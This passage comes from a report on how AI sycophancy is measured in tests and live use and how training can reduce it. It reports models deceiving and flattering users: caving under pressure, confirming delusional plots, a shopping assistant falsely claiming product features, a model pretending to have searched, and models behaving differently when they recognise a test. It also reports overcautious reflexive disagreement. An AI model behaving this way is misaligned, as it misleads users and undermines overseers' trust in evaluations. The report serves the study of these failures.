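The model that always disagrees gets every false belief right and every true one wrong. The new candidate is about as good as the previous release at telling true beliefs from false ones, but it tends to object where the previous release tended to agree, so it looks clearly better when tested only on false beliefs. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in discrimination is about 6 points, so the three-point fall could easily be chance, but the 31-point swing in lean could not. A model that is only less accurate about history would make errors in both directions,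 which lowers its discrimination but leaves its lean near zero.

The other test formats also need cases in which the model should agree with the user. The Reddit forum has cases in which readers sided with the poster. A test of feedback on drafts can include good work by people who are proud of it. A test of pushback needs cases in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user is right to question it.

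Huang and Zhang tested pushback against both right and wrong answers to arithmetic problems. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make Sonnet 4.6 look sycophantic, since pressure raised its rate of change by about 32 points. But about 30 of those points came from replies that visibly reworked the problem, and such replies mostly reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any working, and under the same pressure, 98% of its replies that showed no working changed the answer.

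Overcorrection seems to happen in current models, though the evidence is thin. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's report of slightly more "wet blanket" responses from Sonnet 5, because it comes from a developer comparing two releases. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement whether or not the claim deserves one. Horn's example is Claude Opus 5.5 calling a claim literally wrong but plausible in a weaker version, a formula that Horn says appears constantly. This is one user's impression, not a count, and Horn finds the habit less harmful than GPT-4o's flattery. Ma and colleagues, whose work Huang and Zhang cite, conclude that suppressing sycophancy can also impair rational updating, a model's ability to change its answer when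 it has good reason to.

### Results for current models

Models have become much better at resisting the simplest challenges. Queen and Zou tested 50 findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to each finding. They called a finding expired if its effect had shrunk to a fifth or less of the original. Twenty-two had expired, including six of the 11 on sycophancy and deception. One of the expired findings was that models abandon a correct answer when challenged. However, three findings had grown stronger, including that models' praise follows the user's preference.

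A report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026 seems to point the other way. Its researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and applied increasing pressure, from simple disagreement to claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, though this figure doesn't measure how often models changed their answers overall.

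The two results can both be right. A model counts as having given way even if it does so on only a few questions, and a finding can count as expired based on the overall trend even if the effect is still strong in some models. The climate test also applied more pressure. It is reasonable for a model to shift somewhat in response to fabricated evidence it can't check, so the answers that changed after bare disagreement are more worrying. All the challenged answers were correct, so the test can't show whether the same models would have accepted a valid correction.

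Models may be making less progress on subtler behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations that models offered for and against whatever a person was already inclined to do. All 102 models in its comparison, from 17 companies, gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, including leading models as of September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models were no better or worse than older ones. Some tilt may be justified, because many people lean towards a sensible choice, but it would be odd if that fully explained the tilt in every company's models. The result also suggests that reflexive disagreement, where it exists, hasn't replaced agreement, because a model can quibble with a premise and still list mostly reasons to go ahead.

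*Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (2026) tested four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model on 100 questions with false premises and 100 unethical requests. A language model played a mistaken user who kept pressing for up to 25 turns, adapting its arguments to the replies. Every model gave in more often as the conversation went on, so a test that stops after one or two objections will underestimate the problem. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. When a model's reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position while the answer conceded, so ignorance doesn't explain those failures. Few real users are this persistent, so the benchmark, called SPINE, is a stress test and not an estimate of everyday behaviour.

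Companies' own reports are hard to compare with these results or with each other. Anthropic includes sycophancy as one of several measures in its alignment assessment of Sonnet 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests that use long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and check whether any reply breaks the company's policies. Some sycophantic replies would presumably fail those tests, but a reply can flatter a user without breaking a policy.

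### Testing what users will get

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly, but most people use an app, which may add its own instructions and settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the two can give different results, and notes that companies commonly tune their apps for warmth and rapport. The release test should therefore run on the app's full configuration.

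Tests should cover the model's memory of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people to test how models respond when they have information about the user. Agreement tended to rise, most of all with a stored user profile, which increased it by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with made-up context unrelated to the user, including Llama 4 Scout, where the increase was 15%. A tester should therefore run each prompt with no history, with an irrelevant history and with a realistic profile. Varying the profiles might also reveal the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues' standard tests missed.

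Developers should run the same test on the previous release at the same time. Companies change models and their settings after launch, so a score from six months ago may describe a version that no longer exists. OpenAI reruns its older models for this reason and warns that the new values may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Reusing the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but public prompts can end up in training data. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends adding fresh prompts alongside the fixed ones. If a candidate does much better on the old prompts than on new ones of similar difficulty, it probably learned the old ones in training.

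A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely differed between tests and real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. Still, people don't usually write prompts like "I think the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. When did it fall?", and a model that corrects the date there might not correct it in the third paragraph of a user's speech.

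Developers can get more realistic prompts from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it for disallowed content and deception by taking users' conversations with the previous model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write a new final reply. A developer could test for sycophancy the same way, grading the old and new replies side by side. OpenAI warns that its estimates from this method are sometimes significantly biased. The method also tests only one reply at a time, and the older model helped shape the conversations, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. People who talk to the candidate model may notice things that no prompt set covers, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

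## Monitoring sycophancy in live use

Release tests use prompts chosen in advance, but people using a live model bring it problems that no tester thought of, argue with it for hours, and return the next day to an assistant that may remember what they said. Usage also changes as new people arrive, and companies adjust the assistant's instructions between model releases. A developer has to monitor real conversations to learn how often, and with whom, the model is sycophantic under these conditions.

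Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) illustrates how much the rate of sycophancy can vary by topic. The company sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

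Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Anthropic suspects that pushback makes it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral. But one of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged. A conversation without a challenge can't fail that criterion, so some of the gap probably comes from how sycophancy was measured.

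The overall sycophancy rate can change when the mix of topics changes, even if the model doesn't. If relationship conversations grew from 12% to 20% of the total and Claude behaved as before on every topic, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 10.5%. A developer should compare versions topic by topic before attributing a higher rate to the new one.

### Complaints, ratings and return visits

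Users notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had learned to recognise stock praise at the start of a reply. Others tried informal versions of the tests that developers run before release: they proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretended to be somebody else, asked the same question in a different tone, or gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot.

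Complaints can reveal sycophancy, but they are a poor way to measure it. Users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. Many who notice it never tell the company, because they skip past the compliments, write custom instructions (the subject of about 8% of the discussion) or switch to another product. When annoyed users leave, the ones who remain look more contented. Users can also misremember how different versions behaved. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is roughly backwards if they meant 2025.

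Users disagree about whether sycophancy is a problem. Noshin and colleagues found negative sentiment about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.5% of the discussion and positive sentiment in 10%, based on a rough count of emotional words. Some of the people who welcomed it were dealing with trauma or isolation and said the validation had helped them. A company that makes its assistant more frank should expect complaints about coldness, and it can't judge from the number of complaints whether the change was a mistake.

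Ratings become more useful when the developer also checks whether the rated answer was correct. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, proposes sorting ratings into a two-by-two grid by thumbs-up or thumbs-down and by whether the answer was correct, and watching the thumbs-down on correct answers in particular. The invented numbers below show 1,000 rated answers before and after an update trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

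| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, thumbs up | 700 | 690 |
| Correct, thumbs down | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong, thumbs up | 80 | 190 |
| Wrong, thumbs down | 120 | 80 |

After the update, approval rises from 78% to 88% while accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. Before the update, 100 of the 220 thumbs-down went to correct answers, a warning that training on them would discourage the model from telling people things they didn't want to hear. After the update, that number falls because the model gives fewer unwelcome correct answers, while more wrong answers get a thumbs-up. A developer who tracked only thumbs-down on correct answers would think the problem was going away. That count is most informative before training, and afterwards the developer needs all four combinations of rating and correctness.

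The grid requires somebody to know the right answer, which is feasible for a tax bill or a bug in a program but not for most quarrels. Users may also give a correct answer a thumbs-down because it was slow or badly laid out. The blog suggests asking users separately whether they disagreed with the answer, and using their replies to find cases for review rather than to train the model.

Return visits are even harder to interpret. People come back to an assistant because it is useful, because it agrees with them, or because they have nobody else to talk to, and a usage chart looks the same in all three cases. Checking whether people return more often after conversations that a judge model has flagged as sycophantic than after sound ones on the same topic would help. Even then, people who want validation may be heavier users anyway. Only an A/B test, which assigns the assistant's behaviour at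 random, can show whether sycophancy itself brings people back.

### Judging a sample of conversations

The most direct method is to sample conversations at random and have a judge model grade them. This doesn't rely on users noticing anything, but the judge still makes the errors it makes in release tests, along with others specific to live traffic.

In a release test, the developer usually knows what the user has got wrong. In a live conversation, the judge has only the user's account, so it may not be able to tell, for example, whether the user's partner was unreasonable. It also can't identify sycophancy from wording alone, because the same sympathetic phrase can be courteous in one context and sycophantic in another, as Li and colleagues point out. The judge therefore needs to see the whole reply and the turns before it.

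Checking the judge is also harder because people have to read private conversations. Anthropic's staff checked some of the grades in the guidance study by hand, but only for conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, and those users may not resemble the rest. Some developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, for instance with persona vectors, but they still need to check the results against conversations that people have read.

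Studying long conversations requires the judge to grade each turn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' benchmark, SYCON Bench, records how soon a model changes its position under sustained pressure and how often it shifts. A developer could compute the same two figures from live conversations. Comparing the fiftieth turns of long conversations with the fifth turns of all conversations could mislead, because most conversations end early and people who like being agreed with may be the ones who stay. Comparing early and late turns within the same conversations removes that problem, though the subject may have changed between them.

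In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied how conversations developed once they had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most groups of these conversations escalated. In one group, users began with a suspicion about a colleague or a technical glitch and built it up over 30 to 50 or more exchanges into an organised plot, while Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements mostly stayed at the same level. Because the researchers selected conversations that were already going badly, the result doesn't show how often ordinary long conversations escalate. They also examined each conversation on its own, so they would have missed a belief that grew over a week of separate chats.

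### The GPT-5 measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes one of the few published measurements of sycophancy in live use. OpenAI first tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 (gpt-5-main) scored 0.052, and the reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI then measured random samples of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users with gpt-5-main than with the most recent GPT-4o.

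The live result matters more because nobody picked the prompts. But OpenAI reported only relative reductions, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The company had also used a sycophancy score as one of the rewards in training GPT-5. If the live measurement used a similar score, it would tend to show improvement in the kinds of sycophancy that the score detects and miss other kinds.

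Results were more mixed in an outside test, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table shows the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on three of the benchmark's measures.

| Prompts | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 0.56 → 0.44 | 0.78 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.22 |
| Posts whose author readers blamed | 0.76 → 0.45 | 0.87 → 0.25 | 0.34 → 0.41 |
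| Statements with doubtful assumptions | – | – | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Both sides of the same conflict | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.14 | 0.74 → 0.81 |

In the first two rows, a score is the model's rate minus the rate in human answers. In the third, it is the model's rate minus 0.5, so GPT-5 accepted the assumption about 95% of the time, the highest rate of the 11 models. The last row gives the share of conflicts in which the model behaved this way towards both parties. An eleventh measure, the share of conflicts in which the model told both parties they weren't in the wrong, fell from 0.40 to 0.22.

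GPT-5 did better on eight of the eleven measures, which supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement. But it was still far more affirming than people on general advice, which supports those who say the problem persists. The two sources conflict only over framing, where GPT-5 did worse on three of four sets of prompts.

That exception may matter more than the count suggests. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, found that ELEPHANT's validation measure flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even in a correct and independent reply. When *FIGS* tested two warm replies, only one of which was sound, the validation measure flagged both, and only the framing measure distinguished them. Cold replies written to score well on ELEPHANT passed easily, but most failed the *FIGS* test for appropriate validation. Some of GPT-5's gains could therefore come from being cooler and more direct, while it became more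 willing to accept a doubtful premise. However, many of the statements in the third row are a single sentence, such as a user's belief that their partner doesn't care about them. Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to say how often a good adviser would challenge such a statement straight away.

The differences in sampling could also explain much of the conflict. A random sample of ChatGPT replies includes a lot of coding, homework and email, so the overall rate could improve even if personal advice got worse. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its live sycophancy rates by topic.

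### Estimating live rates before release

OpenAI now tries to predict how often a model will produce unwanted outputs in live use before releasing it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a pilot in which the new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations that users had with its predecessor. OpenAI later used this method for GPT-5.5. From the rewritten replies, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The card gives such estimates for disallowed content and deception, but not for sycophancy.

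OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time, as do the systems that process and grade it, and that the test can't faithfully reproduce every context in which people use the model. The estimates also cover the model alone, without the other safeguards that may catch a bad reply. The company uses the estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests.

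Predicting the rate itself was harder. Estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. In that case, the team expected GPT-5.4 to misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the method was also no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It is most useful when a rate changes, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

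The simulation makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem with ordinary tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests but mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model that is less sycophantic when it recognises a test would therefore be more likely to show its usual sycophancy in the simulation.

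The main worry for sycophancy is still that the method replaces only the last reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were predicting other kinds of misbehaviour, and sycophancy probably depends more than those do on what the user says next. Anthropic uses the same limitation as a stress test, in which a new model continues conversations where an older Claude was sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This tests whether the new model can recover but doesn't measure how often it would get into such a conversation.

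Rates also change between releases. For the typical category, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found more variation while one model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI had updated the assistant's instructions. A developer who compares this month with last month could easily attribute a change to the wrong cause. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions over the same period avoids this problem.

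### When an average hides the harm

Even a large A/B test can miss sycophancy that affects few people. In the experiments with simulated thumbs, the model learned to encourage the 2% of users who rewarded it and treated the rest well. Suppose a live model likewise gives harmful validation to only 2% of users, in half of their conversations. If every user has the same number of conversations, 1% of all conversations are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the rest.

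With the old model, which does no such harm, the judge flags 5% of conversations, all of them wrongly. With the new one it flags

0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%.

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. For 5% and 5.85%, that comes to about 11,100 per arm. A large company can afford this, but on a dashboard the rise would look like noise.

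Among susceptible users, half the conversations are harmful, so the judge flags 0.90 × 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 47.5% of them. The flag rate now rises from 5% to 47.5%, and about 13 conversations per arm are enough to detect the change. The formula is rough for samples this small, and the conversations should come from different people, so a few dozen would be safer. Finding 13 such conversations in a random sample would mean searching about 650, still far fewer than 11,100. Monitoring therefore has to cover groups of users as well as the average.

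It is hard to identify which users are susceptible. Susceptibility may go with loneliness, addiction or mental illness, so a company that looks for susceptible users has to infer things they may never have chosen to reveal. A stored list of these users would be dangerous if it leaked. It could also cause the harm it was meant to detect, because the model in the experiments used this kind of profile to decide whom to encourage. The company would have to keep any such label out of the assistant's memory and training data.

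Sorting conversations by topic is less intrusive, because the developer doesn't have to assess individual users, although topics such as health and spirituality are still sensitive. It may also work nearly as well. Suppose one topic makes up 10% of conversations but contains 80% of the harmful ones. Then 8% of the conversations on that topic are harmful, the judge flags 11.8% of them, and about 260 conversations per arm are enough to detect the rise.

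Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 topics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is about 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5% and raises the sample needed in the last example from 260 to about 490 per arm. That is still manageable, so developers can check groups as well as the average, provided they fix the list of groups in advance to limit false alarms.

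### Studying conversations without reading them

Developers can learn a lot about groups of users without having staff read their chats. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a tool called Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for severity and wrote a short description of each that showed a problem. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The researchers worked from the rates and summaries.

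Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The study also covered two other kinds of harm, handing over moral judgements and handing over personal decisions. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

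These figures are compatible with the 9% in Anthropic's study of guidance. On the scale used here, ordinary sycophancy counts only as mild distortion, while severe distortion means confirming a delusion or inventing information. The guidance study also covered only the roughly 6% of conversations in which people asked for personal advice.

The same method can identify people at risk without listing or profiling them, because the classifier works from a single conversation. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation was potentially harmful. A developer could compare two versions of a model using only these conversations.

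Protecting privacy makes the results less accurate. The larger model's ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Estimates for rare categories are especially vulnerable to error. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for most of the 0.076% rated severe. The researchers also found that the group summaries sometimes misdescribed the underlying conversations, and readers can't tell which summaries are wrong without seeing the originals.

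Deleting old data protects users but makes trends harder to follow. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so its researchers studied change between late 2024 and late 2025 using conversations that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase built up over months instead of jumping at the release, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model. The raters may have changed instead. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave ratings about mistakes, so personal conversations become a larger share of the rated ones.

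Consent also limits which conversations developers can study. OpenAI's work on predicting live rates covered only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions.

Outsiders usually can't run such studies because only the company has the conversations, but they can use public collections instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so an outside group could use WildChat to roughly compare companies.

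Anthropic has tried giving researchers indirect access to newer data. In a 2026 pilot, it ran analyses for Stanford, Oxford and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on about 250,000 conversations each. METR's sample covered the weeks on either side of a model release, so it could compare use before and after. Anthropic paid for the analyses, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed each one before it began.

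## Correcting the training signal

Once tests or monitoring have shown where a model agrees too readily, its developer can change what the next round of training rewards. The easiest changes are to how much ratings count, who gives them and when. The developer can also add written principles, better examples or a penalty for agreement. Fixing the ratings alone may not be enough, because the models that Yang and colleagues studied had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training began.

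### Changing the ratings

The simplest step is to give users' ratings less weight. In the Berlin Wall example, the correction scored 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, and the agreeing answer scored 0 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the agreeing answer leads by

0.9w − (1 − w + 0.2w) = 1.7w − 1.

The correction therefore scores higher as long as approval carries less than about 59% of the weight. But this works only because the correction earns a higher accuracy reward. If the user asks whether to leave a partner, there may be no accuracy score, and the agreeing answer then scores 0.7w higher for any w above zero.

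Dropping the ratings altogether would discard useful information. OpenAI believes that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped make its April 2025 update of GPT-4o sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company still calls the data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer can use thumbs-down ratings to find faults for people to investigate, without training on them.

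The next option is to have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answer. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the answer that confirms it 90% of the time, and people who don't hold it prefer that answer 30% of the time. If authors who hold the belief rate the answers to their own prompts, agreement gets a reward of 2.2 (the log-odds of 90%). If independent raters judge the answers instead and 20% of them share the belief, raters prefer agreement in only 42% of comparisons and its reward falls to −0.3. If 60% share the belief, raters prefer agreement in 66% of comparisons and its reward is still 0.7. Independent rating would therefore stop rewarding agreement with unusual misconceptions but not with common ones.

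These percentages are invented, and the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that authors' ratings produce more sycophantic models is still untested. Independent rating also costs money and reduces users' privacy, since strangers have to read their conversations. These raters may know too little about a user's life to judge the advice.

Neither change helps when an answer looks good to everyone at first and turns out badly later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect the rating after the outcome is known. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked about three products before deciding whether to buy. Only the assistant could see the products' features. When customers rated the assistant immediately, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction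 rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero.

In the hindsight version, a second language model simulated what happened after the customer's decision. The customer rated the assistant only after learning whether the television met the requirement. This removes the incentive to mislead, because nothing the assistant says can change the television's resolution. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't cause them.

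Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants trained in each way.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between these assistants.

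The effect on sycophancy was small. On a public test, the sycophancy rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings, and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. Shopping suits the method unusually well because a product either has a feature or doesn't. The results of marriage advice may take years to appear, and a simulation would have to predict how the absent partner would react. Hindsight ratings also can't correct a false belief that the user never discovers.

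### Written principles and better examples

A developer can replace some human ratings with a model's judgement of how well each answer follows written principles. Anthropic did this to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, after finding that people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas of personal guidance. Its researchers identified ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build artificial scenarios. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution.

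Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance in a test that had it continue conversations that had already turned sycophantic, and it also improved on other kinds of personal guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pushback, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Many other things changed between the models, so Anthropic doesn't claim this training caused the improvement.

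Written principles are easy to apply on a large scale, but the trained model can learn the grader's mistakes. People need to check the principles for flaws. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric for social harmony rewards avoiding corrections. People also need to check the grades, because a grader can misapply a sound principle.

Another approach is to add training examples in which the model keeps a correct answer despite the user's opinion. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an early attempt by Wei and colleagues that used questions about language technology. Sycophancy on that topic fell by 20% on average, but the improvement didn't carry over to politics or philosophy.

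Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, have the model supply its own examples:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as a multiple-choice sum.
2. The researchers add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

Fine-tuning on examples generated for each model reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models without lowering their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose slightly in the two models with 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on answers from an older, weaker model worked less well, so developers should generate new examples for each model.

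Irpan and colleagues also trained the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to match those for the plain question, which reduced sycophancy about as much. In a preliminary experiment, they copied the plain question's activations into a small model while it read the altered question. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

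Consistency training risks teaching a model to repeat its own answer whether or not that answer is right. Every user in the training examples preferred a wrong option, so nothing in them taught the model when a user's opinion is worth considering. A developer should probably add examples in which the user is right and the model changes its answer.

The examples also need to contain the pressure the model has to resist. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on good answers to questions from users who applied no pressure. This made the model easier to sway. On factual questions, the rate at which it kept its position against the strongest claims of authority fell from 95.3% to 80.9%. A second stage of training, with users who did apply pressure, raised the rate to 97.1%.

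### The smallest sufficient penalty

A developer who can't remove the bias from the ratings can still cancel its effect on agreement. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, Shapira and colleagues define

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement.

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reward for all other prompts stays the same. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

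λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ ÷ M₀),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here β is the optimisation pressure, M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the earlier example, agreement is at 30%, the rewards are 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and β is 1. Then M₁ is 2.718, M₀ is 1, and λ is log(2.718) = 1. With the penalty, agreeing answers have a weight of 0.30 × exp(1 − 1) = 0.30 and correcting answers have a weight of 0.70, so agreement stays at 30%. Without the penalty, it would rise to 54%.

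When rewards vary within each group, subtracting the difference between the average rewards can give the wrong result. In the variation where one correction in a hundred is excellent and earns 4, the averages differ by 0.96, but the formula gives a penalty of only 0.57 because training already favours the excellent corrections. Subtracting 0.96 would push agreement down to about 22.5%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the outcome of training as little as possible while ensuring that the model agrees no more often than the base model. They measure the change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce. One part of this divergence depends on the total shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and the other on the relative probabilities of answers within each group. Changing those relative probabilities adds divergence without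 reducing agreement, so the best solution keeps them the same. It lowers the total share of agreeing answers exactly to the base rate, because going further would also add divergence. Subtracting the same amount from the reward for every agreeing answer achieves both. If the reward also favours clear writing, for example, the model still learns to prefer clear corrections to muddled ones.

The penalty stops agreement from increasing but doesn't remove the agreement that was already there. In the example, bringing agreement down to 10% would take a penalty of about 2.35 instead of 1. The developer also has to know which users are mistaken, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to dispute true beliefs. Identifying mistakes is feasible for dates and sums but much harder for accounts of a quarrel.

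Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds average agreement steady across all false-belief prompts. A steady average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the base model agrees 30% of the time on each, but the reward gap is 2 on one and 0 on the other. With β at 1, a shared penalty of about 1.21 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

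Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty on a limited task. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They scaled the penalty so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt. An assistant then wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and for each poem they selected the one with the highest reward.

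Having more answers to choose from made the feedback depend more on whether the user claimed to like the poem under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalized one. However, the experiment only selected among finished answers, and a model in training has far more opportunity to find sycophantic answers that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on overall performance for later work.

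Editing the reward model directly has given mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found and removed a direction associated with agreement in the activations of five reward models. It then measured how often each model abandoned a correct judgement when the user suggested a wrong answer. On one set of difficult questions, all five improved. On mathematics questions, the rate fell from 59.6% to 42.2% in the smallest Skywork model but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% in a model from AllenAI.

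### When the detector makes mistakes

The penalty depends on an agreement detector, which might be a judge model, a small classifier or a probe. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors and that training may exploit them. The worked example shows how this could happen.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of agreeing answers and wrongly flags 10% of correcting ones. It makes the same mistake each time it meets the same kind of answer, for instance by missing agreement that the model expresses only through its choice of evidence. With a penalty of 1, the four kinds of answer have these weights:

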